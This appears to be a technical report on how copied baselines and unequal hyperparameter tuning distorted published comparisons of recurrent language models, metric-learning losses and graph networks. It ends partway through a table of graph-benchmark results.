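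A comparison is fair when each variant gets its own search, with suitable ranges and a comparable budget. Random search can meet these conditions, so fairness does not depend on Bayesian optimisation. A more efficient tuner helps by bringing every variant closer to its best achievable performance within the same budget. If two variants finish very close together, a researcher can repeat the searches with a different kind of tuner. If the lead disappears, it is too small to support a claim about the variants.

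Many tuners now also stop unpromising runs early, which can matter more than how they choose settings. Haughey and Leith, in *Hyperparameter Optimisation Methods For Transformer Neural Nets*, compared five methods on a small language model under equal time limits. Every method eventually found good settings, but random search was consistently the slowest. Adding early stopping to Bayesian optimisation let it run about five times as many trials and find good settings sooner. But because early stopping ends runs based on their first results, a variant that learns slowly at first and finishes well could lose its best trials. The stopping rule therefore needs as much scrutiny as the search space.

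## Recurrent language models retuned in 2017

By 2017, several research groups had reported recurrent neural networks that predicted text better than the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used Gaussian-process Bayesian optimisation to tune the hyperparameters of the LSTM and two of its successors separately. The LSTM beat both successors on two word-level datasets and roughly tied with one of them on a character-level dataset.

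The untuned scores in this case come from earlier papers, each of which used its own settings and code. The published ranking is therefore not strictly a comparison under shared defaults, but it is the ranking a reader of those papers would have believed.

### Perplexity and the three architectures

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Perplexity measures how well it does this on a text of N words:

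perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th word before receiving it as input. A model that spread its probability evenly over 10,000 words would have a perplexity of 10,000. A perplexity of 60 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

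The main benchmark was the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) lists 929,000 words for training, 73,000 for validation and 82,000 for testing, with a vocabulary of 10,000.

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries a state forward. In an LSTM, part of that state is a memory c, a list of numbers that the network updates at every word:

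c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ j_t

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists element by element. The forget gate f_t, with values between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep. The candidate j_t holds new content, and the input gate i_t sets how much of it to add.

Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) introduced the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) in *Recurrent Highway Networks*. An RHN passes its state through several layers between one word and the next, and their best model used ten. With only one layer, an RHN is essentially a variant of the LSTM.

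The other newcomer came from neural architecture search (NAS). In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a controller network to propose recurrent cells, the small circuits that update the state at each word. They let it propose up to 15,000 cells and trained each one on Penn Treebank for 35 passes through the data, with all other hyperparameters fixed. They then took the cell with the best validation perplexity and ran a grid search over its learning rate, dropout rates and other training settings.

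### How the published scores arose

The published test perplexities on Penn Treebank were 64.0 for the NAS cell with 25 million parameters, 65.4 for the RHN and 78.4 for a large LSTM. The LSTM score came from Zaremba and colleagues, who wanted to show that dropout could work in recurrent networks. Their large model had two layers of 1,500 units, 65% dropout and an initial learning rate of 1, and they describe no search for these values. Zoph and Le copied this and other LSTM scores from earlier papers and compared them with a cell they had tuned.

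Zilly and colleagues named an LSTM with a perplexity of 73.2 as their directly comparable baseline, because it used the same kind of dropout as the RHN and also shared one table of word vectors between input and output. Another LSTM, with 28 million parameters, had already reached a better score of 69.0, but the RHN still appeared to lead it by 3.6 points.

### Equal parameter budgets and separate searches

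Melis and colleagues put all three architectures into one codebase and tested them on Penn Treebank at the same two sizes, 10 million and 24 million trainable parameters. The models were LSTMs with one, two and four layers, an RHN with five layers and a NAS cell with one.

For each model they tuned six hyperparameters: the learning rate, the weight decay, the dropout rates on the input, the recurrent state and the output, and the input embedding ratio. This ratio divides the parameter budget between the word vectors and the recurrent cell. LSTMs with more than one layer had a seventh hyperparameter, the dropout rate between layers.

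Melis and colleagues used Google Vizier, which picked batches of trials by expected improvement. They ran the tuner until it appeared to have converged, rather than for a fixed number of trials. If the searches had converged, every architecture should have fallen only slightly short of its best possible performance.

They scored each trial on the benchmark's single validation set and did not cross-validate. This saved compute and kept their results comparable with earlier papers, but running thousands of trials on one validation set could have introduced selection bias.

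### The ranking on Penn Treebank

The table gives test perplexities. For the LSTM, the tuned scores are those of the depth with the best validation score at each size.

| Architecture | Published | Tuned, 10 million parameters | Tuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |

Retuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. At 24 million parameters, its tuned perplexity was 20.1 points lower than its published score, while the NAS cell's fell by 4.3 points and the RHN's by 3.2. The tunability identity from the start of the report applies here with the signs reversed. The LSTM trails the RHN by 13.0 points in the published scores. If the tuned scores are taken as each architecture's best, the LSTM's true lead is 3.9 points, and the published comparison is distorted by 16.9 points against it.

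The tuned LSTM was also much smaller than the published one. Melis and colleagues list the large LSTM at 24 million parameters, but Zilly and colleagues put it at 66 million, as do Zoph and Le. The higher figure fits the published dimensions, since two layers of 1,500 units need about 36 million weights and separate input and output tables for 10,000 words need another 30 million.

The results also cast doubt on Zilly and colleagues' claim that depth alone cut the perplexity of RHNs from 90.6 at depth 1 to 65.4 at depth 10. They had trained RHNs of every depth from 1 to 10 with the same hyperparameters, then lowered the weight decay for the best ten-layer model. A one-layer RHN is similar to an LSTM, and Melis and colleagues reached 59.6 by tuning a one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters. The one-layer RHN would probably have scored far better than 90.6 with hyperparameters tuned for it.

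### Borrowed settings on Wikitext-2

Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, is about twice the size of Penn Treebank and has a vocabulary of over 30,000 words. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier papers had produced their Wikitext-2 results with settings tuned on Penn Treebank. To measure the cost of this, they ran the one-layer LSTM both ways:

| Model | 10 million parameters | 24 million parameters |
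|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM, settings from Penn Treebank | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| One-layer LSTM, tuned on Wikitext-2 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| NAS cell, tuned on Wikitext-2 | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| RHN, tuned on Wikitext-2 | 79.5 | 75.6 |

The LSTM did 10.4 points worse with borrowed settings than with tuned ones at the larger size, and 14.1 points worse at the smaller. The tuned LSTM beat the NAS cell and the RHN at both sizes, but with borrowed settings it would have lost to both, although its 0.7-point deficit to the larger RHN is too small to mean much. Melis and colleagues did not run the NAS cell or the RHN with borrowed settings, so the table cannot show how the three models would have ranked if none had been tuned.

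Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, used almost the same hyperparameters on both datasets, mainly raising the input dropout and batch size for Wikitext-2. Their LSTM, with 33 million parameters, still reached a perplexity of 65.8 on Wikitext-2.

The NAS cell did relatively worse on Wikitext-2 than on Penn Treebank, where Zoph and Le had selected it from thousands of candidates. Melis and colleagues suggested that its design might have overfitted to Penn Treebank, but said they would need results from deeper versions to be sure.

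### A near tie on Enwik8

Enwik8 consists of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. The usual measure is bits per character, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to each character. Lower is better. With 46 million parameters, the LSTM and the RHN both scored 1.30 and the NAS cell scored 1.33. With 27 million, the LSTM and the RHN both scored 1.31 and the NAS cell scored 1.40.

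The tie is only weak evidence about which architecture can perform better. Melis and colleagues trained for only 14 passes through the data, about a tenth as long as Zilly and colleagues, whose published RHN had reached 1.27 at the same size. The retuned RHN did worse than that, so the search cannot have found the architecture's best performance.

### Noise and the cost of the search

To check for lucky runs, Melis and colleagues retrained models with the best settings for the two word-level datasets, using new random seeds. The variation between runs was about 0.4 points on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2. Most of it remained when they reused the same seed, because the graphics processor did not always add numbers in the same order. The tuner's best validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns, so selecting the best scores had overstated performance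 only slightly.

After also allowing for the limited size of the validation and test sets, they considered a gap of 1.0 between models robust. On Penn Treebank, the LSTM's lead of 3.9 over the RHN is well above that threshold, and its lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell is above it by less.

The search for the four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. Zaremba and colleagues' large LSTM had taken a day to train on one graphics processor, and at that speed 1,500 runs would take about four years of processor time. Melis and colleagues admitted that they had no practical solution to the amount of computing required. They suggested, among other things, setting up "leagues" in which models compete within fixed computing budgets.

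They also estimated how many trials a grid search would have needed. Most settings close to the best one, within 15–25% of each hyperparameter's range, gave perplexities within 3.0 of the best. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters should therefore include a setting about that good. They give the size of this grid as 6⁵, or nearly 8,000 trials, but it is 5⁶, or 15,625, so they understate the advantage of Bayesian optimisation. Even with that many trials, a grid search might leave a model's perplexity 3.0 above its best, which is more than twice the gap between the LSTM and the NAS cell.

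### Did the setup favour the LSTM?

Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, and some of their results suggest it may have. The LSTM was tried at three depths, while the RHN ran only at depth 5 and the NAS cell only at depth 1 on the word-level datasets. With one layer each and 24 million parameters, the LSTM scored 59.5 on Penn Treebank and the NAS cell 59.7, effectively a tie. At 10 million parameters, however, the one-layer LSTM led by 3.1 points.

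They also modified the LSTM slightly, capping the input gate at 1 − f_t so that the memory could not grow without limit. Without the cap, the four-layer model scored 61.3, which would put it behind the NAS cell and only 0.9 ahead of the RHN. The cap did not help the small one-layer LSTM, which scored 58.9 without it and 59.6 with it.

The type of dropout could even change the winner. In the main comparison, Melis and colleagues used variational dropout, which switches off the same units at every word. When they replaced it with recurrent dropout, which acts on the updates to the memory, the 24-million-parameter RHN improved to 61.0 and the four-layer LSTM worsened to 62.9. A comparison at that size using only recurrent dropout would therefore have favoured the RHN. With the better dropout for each model, the LSTM leads by 2.7 points.

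These results support the claim that the RHN had no real advantage over the LSTM on these word-level benchmarks. The ranking of the LSTM and the NAS cell is less certain because it depends on depth, size and the form of the gates. Melis and colleagues concluded that the three architectures were closely matched, but that hardly fits the results on Wikitext-2, where the RHN trailed by almost 10 points.

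They attributed the RHN's small improvement to its inventors having already tuned it more thoroughly, which they called nearly unavoidable when developing a model. The earlier tuning affects how much each architecture gained from retuning, but it does not undermine the ranking of the retuned models.

More seriously, the published scores came from different codebases, so hyperparameter values cannot account for the LSTM's whole gain of 20 points. Zaremba and colleagues used neither variational dropout nor shared word vectors. When Melis and colleagues removed these one at a time from the tuned LSTM, its perplexity rose by 6.2 and 4.9 points. The old baseline lacked both a thorough hyperparameter search and the two years of progress in training methods that had improved the RHN's published score.

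Merity and colleagues provided independent evidence the same year, using a different optimiser and different forms of dropout, and choosing their settings by trial and error. Their three-layer LSTM reached 57.3 on Penn Treebank with 24 million parameters, so the LSTM's strength did not depend on Vizier or on one codebase. They did not retrain the RHN or the NAS cell, so their result does not show how much those models could have gained from the same methods. Without dropout on the recurrent weights, their LSTM scored 68.9, which was worse than the published scores for both the RHN and the NAS cell.

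### Later work on recurrent models

Papers continued to compare models using copied scores. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) reported a perplexity of 55.8 on Penn Treebank for a cell found by an architecture search that used much less compute than earlier ones. They had not tuned extensively, and wrote that the improvement was "only due to the cell's architecture". *DARTS* (2018), another paper on architecture search, reports that the same cell scored 63.1 with their released code and 58.6 with the training setup used for *DARTS*. That 4.5-point difference comes from training, and neither score beats the tuned LSTM's 58.3.

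The cell introduced in *DARTS* scored better, at 55.7, and the paper presents this as evidence that architecture search adds something to hyperparameter tuning. But the LSTM score it used for comparison was the 58.3 from 2017, not the result of a new run in the same setup. On Wikitext-2, the new cell scored 69.6 with 33 million parameters, worse than the tuned LSTM's 65.9 with 24 million.

A year later, Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019), in *Mogrifier LSTM*, lowered the plain LSTM's perplexity on Penn Treebank to 54.6, better than the *DARTS* cell. They used the same tuner and tuned the same hyperparameters as in 2017, but changed parts of the setup that had been fixed. For example, they trained on windows of 70 words instead of 35 and averaged the weights late in training. The 2017 score had been the best for one search space and one training procedure, and the LSTM improved by a further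 3.7 points when the setup changed.

The same study shows that a new architecture can keep its lead under equal tuning. In the Mogrifier, the current word and the network's previous output repeatedly rescale each other before they enter an ordinary LSTM. It scored 51.0, which was 3.6 points better than the LSTM in the same setup. Its search had two extra hyperparameters, one of which was the number of rescaling rounds. With zero rounds the model is a plain LSTM, so the search could have removed the rescaling if it did not help. The multiplicative LSTM, an earlier design with a similar idea, did not beat the plain LSTM in this kind of comparison. Under a shorter training schedule, its validation perplexity was 57.8, against 57.5 for the plain LSTM.

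Melis and colleagues also found a larger selection effect than in 2017. When they retrained the LSTM with its best settings, its perplexity averaged about 0.7 points worse than in the best tuning run, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

On Enwik8 their LSTM scored 1.195 bits per character with 48 million parameters, compared with 1.30 in 2017. They said the earlier study's 50-character training window had been too short for character models. Melis (2022) estimated in *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* that training a Mogrifier for 200 passes instead of 29 lowered its validation score by a further 0.035. When the LSTM and the RHN tied in 2017, both were well short of what recurrent models could reach.

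By then the main rival was the Transformer. Melis brought the Mogrifier down to 48.5 on Penn Treebank and a version with a modified LSTM cell to 47.9. The best-known Transformer result at that size was 54.5, but Melis had taken the Transformer scores from other papers and warned that the comparison was not necessarily fair, since nobody had tuned those models by the same method.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, tuned transformers and newer alternatives such as Mamba and Hyena in over 3,000 runs, using a grid search over learning rates. Their main task tests whether a model can look up pairs it has just read, such as recalling that 7 followed C. Transformers with two layers solved it across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most learning rates and came close to their best scores only within a narrow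 band.

An earlier study had tried only a few widely spaced learning rates, which could all fall outside that band. With a finer grid, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its hidden state, which earlier researchers had considered impossible for such models. Hyena also improved, but still performed worse than the Transformers when the networks were narrow. Every architecture had received the same number of trials on the coarse grid, but only the Transformers could do well in almost any of them.

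## Loss functions for image similarity, tuned with cross-validation

Research on image retrieval also relied on copied baseline scores. From 2016 to 2019, papers on deep metric learning proposed many new loss functions, and many claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned old and new losses separately, using Bayesian optimisation with a cross-validated score. The 2006 method roughly matched the best new method on one dataset and trailed on two others, but by much less than the papers had claimed.

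As with the language models, the earlier scores came from different codebases. A 2016 implementation is the closest thing to a default setting, and later papers copied its results.

### Contrastive and triplet losses

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that the embeddings of similar images are close together and those of dissimilar images are far apart. An image search can then return the images whose embeddings are nearest to that of the query image. This also works for classes that were not in the training data, so it is useful for tasks such as face verification.

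The loss function is the quantity that training tries to reduce. The contrastive loss works on pairs of images:

L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, d_n is the distance between two images of different classes, and [ ]₊ replaces a negative value with zero. Training pulls same-class pairs together until their distance is at most m_pos (often 0), and pushes different-class pairs apart until their distance is at least m_neg. The same two thresholds apply to every pair, even though some classes vary more in appearance than others.

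The triplet loss compares distances instead. It takes an anchor image, a positive image from the same class and a negative image from another class:

L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The loss is zero when the negative is at least the margin m further from the anchor than the positive is. Suppose the positive is at distance 0.6 and the negative at 0.8. With m = 0.1 the loss is zero, and the triplet has no effect on training. With m = 1 the loss is 0.8, and training keeps adjusting the embeddings even though the images are already in the right order. Musgrave and colleagues scaled every embedding to length 1, so two images could be at most 2 apart, and a margin of 1 would be half the available range.

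Most later losses either build on these two or turn the task into classification by learning one or more reference vectors for each training class. ArcFace and CosFace are classification losses from face verification, and metric learning papers had consistently left them out of their experiments.

### Precision@1 and MAP@R

Most papers reported Precision@1, the percentage of queries whose nearest neighbour belongs to the right class. This ignores everything after the first result. Musgrave and colleagues preferred mean average precision at R (MAP@R), where R is the number of other images in the query's class. For one query,

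MAP@R = (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(R)) / R

P(i) is the share of correct images among the first i results if the i-th result is correct, and zero otherwise. Suppose R = 10 and only the first and tenth results are correct. The score is (1 + 2/10)/10, or 12%. If only the first and second are correct, the score is (1 + 1)/10, or 20%. Precision@1 is 100% in both cases.

### How low baselines spread

The standard datasets were CUB200 (photographs of 200 bird species), Cars196 (196 car models) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (about 20,000 products). The online supplement to *A Metric Learning Reality Check* lists the Precision@1 scores that eleven papers gave for the contrastive loss. The earliest, a 2016 paper on the lifted structure loss, gave 26.4% on CUB200, 21.7% on Cars196 and 42% on SOP. Four later papers gave the same figures, though one left out Cars196. Three others all gave 27.2% on CUB200,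 27.6% on Cars196 and 37.5% on SOP.

These scores were suspiciously low. The 2016 paper used GoogleNet, a network already trained to classify general photographs from ImageNet. When Musgrave and colleagues tested GoogleNet on CUB200 without any metric learning, it scored 41.1%. If the two scores are comparable, training with the contrastive loss lowered the score by almost 15 points. The embedding sizes may have differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

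Musgrave and colleagues found two faults in the 2016 implementation. First, it drew only N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from a batch of N images. A batch of 32, with four images from each of eight classes, contains 496 possible pairs and 2,688 possible triplets, but this method would use only 16 pairs or about 10 triplets. Second, it used a triplet margin of 1. When they tuned the margin, the best values were 0.096 on CUB200, 0.119 on Cars196 and 0.045 on SOP.

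A low baseline makes a small improvement look large. In Musgrave and colleagues' experiments, ArcFace scored 60.2% on CUB200. That is 128% better than the copied score of 26.4% for the contrastive loss, but less than 1% better than the 59.7% that the contrastive loss reached in the same experiments. Many papers claimed relative gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

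### Fifty trials per loss

Musgrave and colleagues tested thirteen losses and ran one of them a second time with a procedure for picking informative pairs. All fourteen methods started from BN-Inception, another network pretrained on ImageNet, and produced embeddings of 128 numbers. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 trials of Bayesian optimisation, each scored by 4-fold cross-validation.

The data was split by class rather than by image. On CUB200, the first 100 species were for tuning and the other 100 for the final test. The tuning species formed four groups of 25, so each fold trained on 75 species and validated on the remaining 25. The final test uses species not seen in training. Splitting the images at random would have put the same species in both the training and validation sets, and the tuner might have selected settings that work well only on species seen in training.

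After each search, they took the best setting and repeated the training ten times, producing four models each time, one per fold. They scored each model separately on the test classes and averaged the results. They also joined the four models' embeddings into a single 512-number embedding and scored that. The searches alone required 3 datasets × 14 methods × 50 trials × 4 folds, or 8,400 training runs.

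The paper does not name the predictive model behind the Bayesian optimisation. The benchmark's code uses Ax, an open-source optimisation package, according to *Hyperparameter optimization*, a page in the code's documentation. By default, Ax chooses a strategy to suit the search space. For a simple numerical space in Ax's *Generation Strategy (GS) Tutorial*, it chooses five evenly spread trials followed by a Gaussian process with expected improvement. According to a log in NEXTorch's *Example 13*, Ax chooses the Gaussian process because there are more continuous hyperparameters than options for any categorical ones. The losses had only numerical hyperparameters, so the searches almost certainly used a Gaussian process, unless the benchmark's code overrode the default.

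Each loss got the same number of trials, but those with more hyperparameters had search spaces that were harder to cover. The triplet loss had one hyperparameter, the margin, while SoftTriple, a 2019 loss, had five. Some searches may also have stopped at the edge of their range. In the documentation's example for MultiSimilarity, another 2019 loss, the hyperparameter alpha ranges from 0.01 to 100, and the best value on CUB200 was exactly 0.01. If the actual search used that range, a lower value might have done better.

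### The tuned ranking

The table shows MAP@R for nine of the fourteen methods and for the pretrained network alone, using embeddings of 128 numbers. The ± values are 95% confidence intervals over the ten runs.

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | – | 14.53 | 5.64 | 21.36 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 21.18 ± 0.28 | 17.24 ± 0.35 | 40.37 ± 0.28 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 18.75 ± 0.15 | 15.82 ± 0.36 | 37.70 ± 0.38 |
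| Margin | 2017 | 18.11 ± 0.17 | 16.40 ± 0.20 | 36.47 ± 0.39 |
| Normalised softmax | 2017 | 20.96 ± 0.11 | 18.73 ± 0.20 | 42.35 ± 0.16 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 21.21 ± 0.22 | 18.80 ± 0.12 | 40.69 ± 0.21 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 21.49 ± 0.16 | 17.11 ± 0.18 | 41.11 ± 1.22 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 19.09 ± 0.16 | 15.94 ± 0.34 | 38.88 ± 0.25 |
| MultiSimilarity | 2019 | 20.15 ± 0.14 | 19.32 ± 0.18 | 41.15 ± 0.38 |
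| SoftTriple | 2019 | 21.31 ± 0.14 | 18.89 ± 0.16 | 40.92 ± 0.20 |

ArcFace came first on CUB200, MultiSimilarity on Cars196 and normalised softmax on SOP. The contrastive loss finished fourth, seventh and eighth out of fourteen. It beat the margin loss and FastAP on all three datasets, although both are more than a decade newer.

Some of the differences between losses are real. On Cars196, the contrastive loss is 2.08 behind MultiSimilarity, a gap several times the width of either interval, and the triplet loss is clearly behind the leaders on every dataset. On CUB200, however, the contrastive loss is only 0.31 behind ArcFace, and their intervals overlap. Musgrave and colleagues described the trend over the years as relatively flat, which is fair for progress since 2006 but does not mean that all the losses are equally good.

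Earlier papers based their claims on Precision@1, so it is the fairer measure for comparison. The best method's relative gain in Precision@1 over the contrastive loss was 0.7% on CUB200, 7.0% on Cars196 and 3.3% on SOP.

The ranking of the two losses from 2006 also reversed. In the copied 2016 figures, the triplet loss scored 36.1% against the contrastive loss's 26.4% on CUB200, and 39.1% against 21.7% on Cars196, with almost no difference on SOP. After tuning, the contrastive loss led by 2 to 4 points on all three datasets.

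The ranking also depends on how the embeddings are combined. On Cars196, ArcFace ranked ninth with 128-dimensional embeddings but third with the joined 512-dimensional embeddings. On SOP, joining the embeddings put ArcFace first instead of normalised softmax, but the difference is too small to distinguish the two given the confidence intervals.

### Batch size and the other shared settings

The tuner searched only the hyperparameters that belonged to each loss, such as margins, temperatures and the learning rate of any class vectors. Everything else was the same for all methods, so for those settings the study was still a shared-default comparison. The main network always trained with the RMSprop optimiser, a learning rate of 0.000001 and, in the main experiments, a batch size of 32.

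Musgrave and colleagues tested one of them by repeating the CUB200 searches with a batch size of 256:

| Loss | MAP@R, batch of 32 | MAP@R, batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 21.18 ± 0.28 | 21.03 ± 0.10 |
| Triplet | 18.75 ± 0.15 | 19.02 ± 0.23 |
| ArcFace | 21.49 ± 0.16 | 21.60 ± 0.15 |
| FastAP | 19.09 ± 0.16 | 21.32 ± 0.17 |
| MultiSimilarity | 20.15 ± 0.14 | 21.94 ± 0.09 |

FastAP rose from eleventh place to sixth, and from 2.1 points behind the contrastive loss to 0.3 ahead. From the results with the smaller batch, a reader could reasonably have concluded that FastAP was a poor loss, even though it had its own 50-trial search.

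The reason is that FastAP estimates average precision, a measure of how well a ranked list puts the right images first, using only the images in the current batch. *Deep Metric Learning to Rank* (2019), which introduced FastAP, predicts that larger batches will better approximate the ranking over the whole dataset, and reports faster convergence on SOP as the batch grows from 32 to 256. Its own results came from batches of 96 to 320, depending on the network, so a batch of 32 was well outside the conditions FastAP was designed for.

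Musgrave and colleagues described the other results as roughly unchanged, but MultiSimilarity gained 1.8 points and moved from eighth place to first. At a batch size of 32 it trailed ArcFace by 1.3 points, and at 256 it led by 0.3, with intervals that do not overlap. The winner on CUB200 therefore depended on batch size, which the search had left fixed. Musgrave and colleagues did not repeat the test on Cars196 or SOP, where FastAP also ranked low, so FastAP's scores there may understate what it can do.

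The larger batch also changed the best values of the hyperparameters that the tuner did control. FastAP sorts distances into bins, and its best number of bins rose from 17 to 86. Reusing the smaller batch's settings might have hidden part of FastAP's improvement.

In the supplement, Musgrave and colleagues answer the objection that fixing so many settings is unfair. They say there is no theoretical reason to expect a different network, optimiser or learning rate to favour one loss over another, and that adding hyperparameters on speculation would make the search space too large. They accept that batch size is an exception, because a larger batch gives pair and triplet losses many more combinations to learn from. They chose 32 to save computing time, and note that people who train on large images may not have the memory for larger batches.

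The argument about compute is reasonable, but the theoretical one is weaker. RMSprop divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a loss with larger values does not automatically lead to larger steps. That removes one source of unfairness, but the fourteen methods may still work best at different learning rates. Without a test at other learning rates, we can't tell whether this setting hurt the results of some losses, as batch size did for FastAP.

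### Tuning, architecture and test-set feedback

Musgrave and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results do not isolate the effect of tuning. Measuring that effect directly would require running the same losses with default hyperparameters in the same code, and the paper does not report such runs.

Architecture accounts for part of the difference. Before any metric learning, BN-Inception scored 51.1% on CUB200, 10 points more than GoogleNet. The score for the contrastive loss rose by 33 points, from the copied 26.4% to 59.7%. If the network's 10-point advantage carried over in full, about 23 points would be due to better use of the pairs, better hyperparameters and other changes to training. This is only a rough estimate, because the advantage may not carry over exactly.

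Differences in architecture also helped new methods directly. The supplement lists seven papers that compared a method on a stronger network with competitors on a weaker one without saying so, and four that did the same with embedding size. Some papers also used more varied image cropping than they described. The code for one 2019 paper includes a note that freezing part of the pretrained network added 2 points on CUB200, but the paper leaves this out.

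A strong baseline did not require Bayesian optimisation either. According to the supplement, *Deep Metric Learning with Hierarchical Triplet Loss* (2018) reported a Precision@1 of 79.2% on Cars196 and 72.6% on SOP for the plain triplet loss. The older copied scores were 39.1% and 42.1%. Musgrave and colleagues' joined embeddings scored almost the same as the 2018 paper, at 79.1% and 72.7%. Better implementation and a better network may therefore account for most of the triplet loss's improvement.

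The effect of test-set feedback is harder to quantify. None of the papers in the supplement's lists used a validation set. Most checked accuracy on the test classes at intervals during training and reported the best value, and they also chose hyperparameters by test accuracy. This would tend to favour a new method over a copied baseline, because researchers could keep adjusting the new method while the baseline stayed fixed. Cross-validation removed the problem for every loss, but it was introduced together with all the other changes, so the share of the difference due to test-set feedback is unknown.

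The reversal between the contrastive and triplet losses is better evidence about settings because both 2016 scores came from the same implementation and network, so architecture cannot explain their order. The cause could still be how pairs and triplets were sampled rather than the margin, and only the margin is a hyperparameter in the usual sense.

### Other re-evaluations

*Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) reached similar conclusions with a different protocol. It compared twelve methods under equal conditions on the same three datasets. Several did much better than expected with the right configuration, while some newer methods did significantly worse than their papers had suggested. Musgrave and colleagues noted that this comparison mostly covered methods from 2017 or earlier and did not address tuning on the test set.

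In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) studied loss functions, training settings and how batches are put together. Under consistent conditions, they found "much higher saturation than indicated by literature", meaning progress had levelled off more than the published scores implied. They tuned with a small grid around the values in the original papers and, according to Musgrave and colleagues, did not deal with test-set feedback either.

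Musgrave and colleagues credited cross-validation and Bayesian optimisation with greatly reducing the differences between losses. Roth and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with a small grid search, so comparing the losses under equal conditions probably mattered more than the choice of tuner. The agreement also makes it less likely that the flat trend came from one codebase or one set of fixed values.

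*Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2022) starts from the finding that the losses perform mostly alike when compared on equal terms, and examines whether the networks also learn to rely on the same features of an image. Two losses with the same MAP@R could still retrieve different images, so equal scores do not make them interchangeable.

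## Graph networks against graph transformers

In graph research, the weak baselines came from a benchmark. *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues, 2022) published five datasets with baseline scores, in which graph transformers clearly beat older message-passing networks. Later papers often cited those scores instead of rerunning the older networks. *Where Did the Gap Go?* (Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues, 2023) then retuned three message-passing networks and a leading transformer, GPS. All three networks overtook GPS on two datasets and roughly tied with it on a third, while GPS kept a clear lead on the other two.

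The default settings in this dispute are those used for the published baselines. Tönshoff and colleagues tuned with a simple sweep rather than Bayesian optimisation. A later study of toxicity data used Bayesian optimisation with a cross-validated score.

### Message passing and global attention

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A message-passing network stores a list of numbers for each node and updates it at every layer, using the lists of the node's direct neighbours:

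new h_v = update(h_v, aggregate of h_u over all neighbours u of v)

The networks differ in how they combine a node's neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages them with fixed weights, GatedGCN learns how much each neighbour should contribute, and GINE sums them and passes the result through a small neural network.

After L layers, a node has received information from at most L edges away. More layers extend this reach, but the number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially, and the network has to compress their information into one fixed-length vector. Researchers call the resulting loss of information over-squashing.

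A graph transformer avoids this problem by using attention, which lets every node draw on every other node in a single layer. The computation required grows with the square of the number of nodes. *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (De Schouwer, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Dong, 2026) puts the practical limit for full attention at a few thousand nodes. GPS is a hybrid whose layers each contain a message-passing step, a global attention step and a two-layer feed-forward network.

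Dwivedi and colleagues built their benchmark because many popular datasets depended mainly on local structure, so they could not show whether attention helped. They chose larger graphs and tasks that seemed to need distant information:

- Peptides-func and Peptides-struct use the same 15,535 molecules, with 151 atoms on average. The first task is to predict a peptide's functions, the second its structural properties.
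- PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP divide photographs into as many as 500 regions, and the network labels each region.
- PCQM-Contact asks which atoms are close together in space although they are far apart in the graph.

They cited the size of the graphs, the nature of each task and the likely role of global structure as reasons to think these tasks require long-range information, but they had no proof.

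### A plain sweep with 500,000 parameters

Tönshoff and colleagues started each model from one configuration and changed a single hyperparameter at a time. They tried three values each for the dropout rate, the number of layers, the learning rate, the depth of the prediction head and the positional encoding (extra inputs that describe where a node sits in the graph). For GPS, they also varied the internal message-passing network and the type of normalisation. They then tried combining the best value of each hyperparameter, and kept the configuration with the best validation score overall.

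This amounts to at most 12 configurations for a message-passing network and 14 for GPS, compared with 243 and 972 for full grids. They tried fewer on the two largest datasets. They adjusted each network's width to stay within the benchmark's limit of 500,000 parameters, ran each configuration once, and averaged the final scores over four random seeds.

The table gives the published score, then the retuned one. Higher is better except on Peptides-struct, where the score is an error.

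| Dataset | GCN | GINE | GatedGCN | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func (average precision) | 0.5930 → 0.6860 | 0.5498 → 0.6621 | 0.6069 → 0.6765 | 0.6535 → 0.6534 |
| Peptides-struct (mean absolute error) | 0.3496 → 0.2460 | 0.3547 → 0.2473 | 0.3357 → 0.2477 | 0.2500 → 0.2509 |
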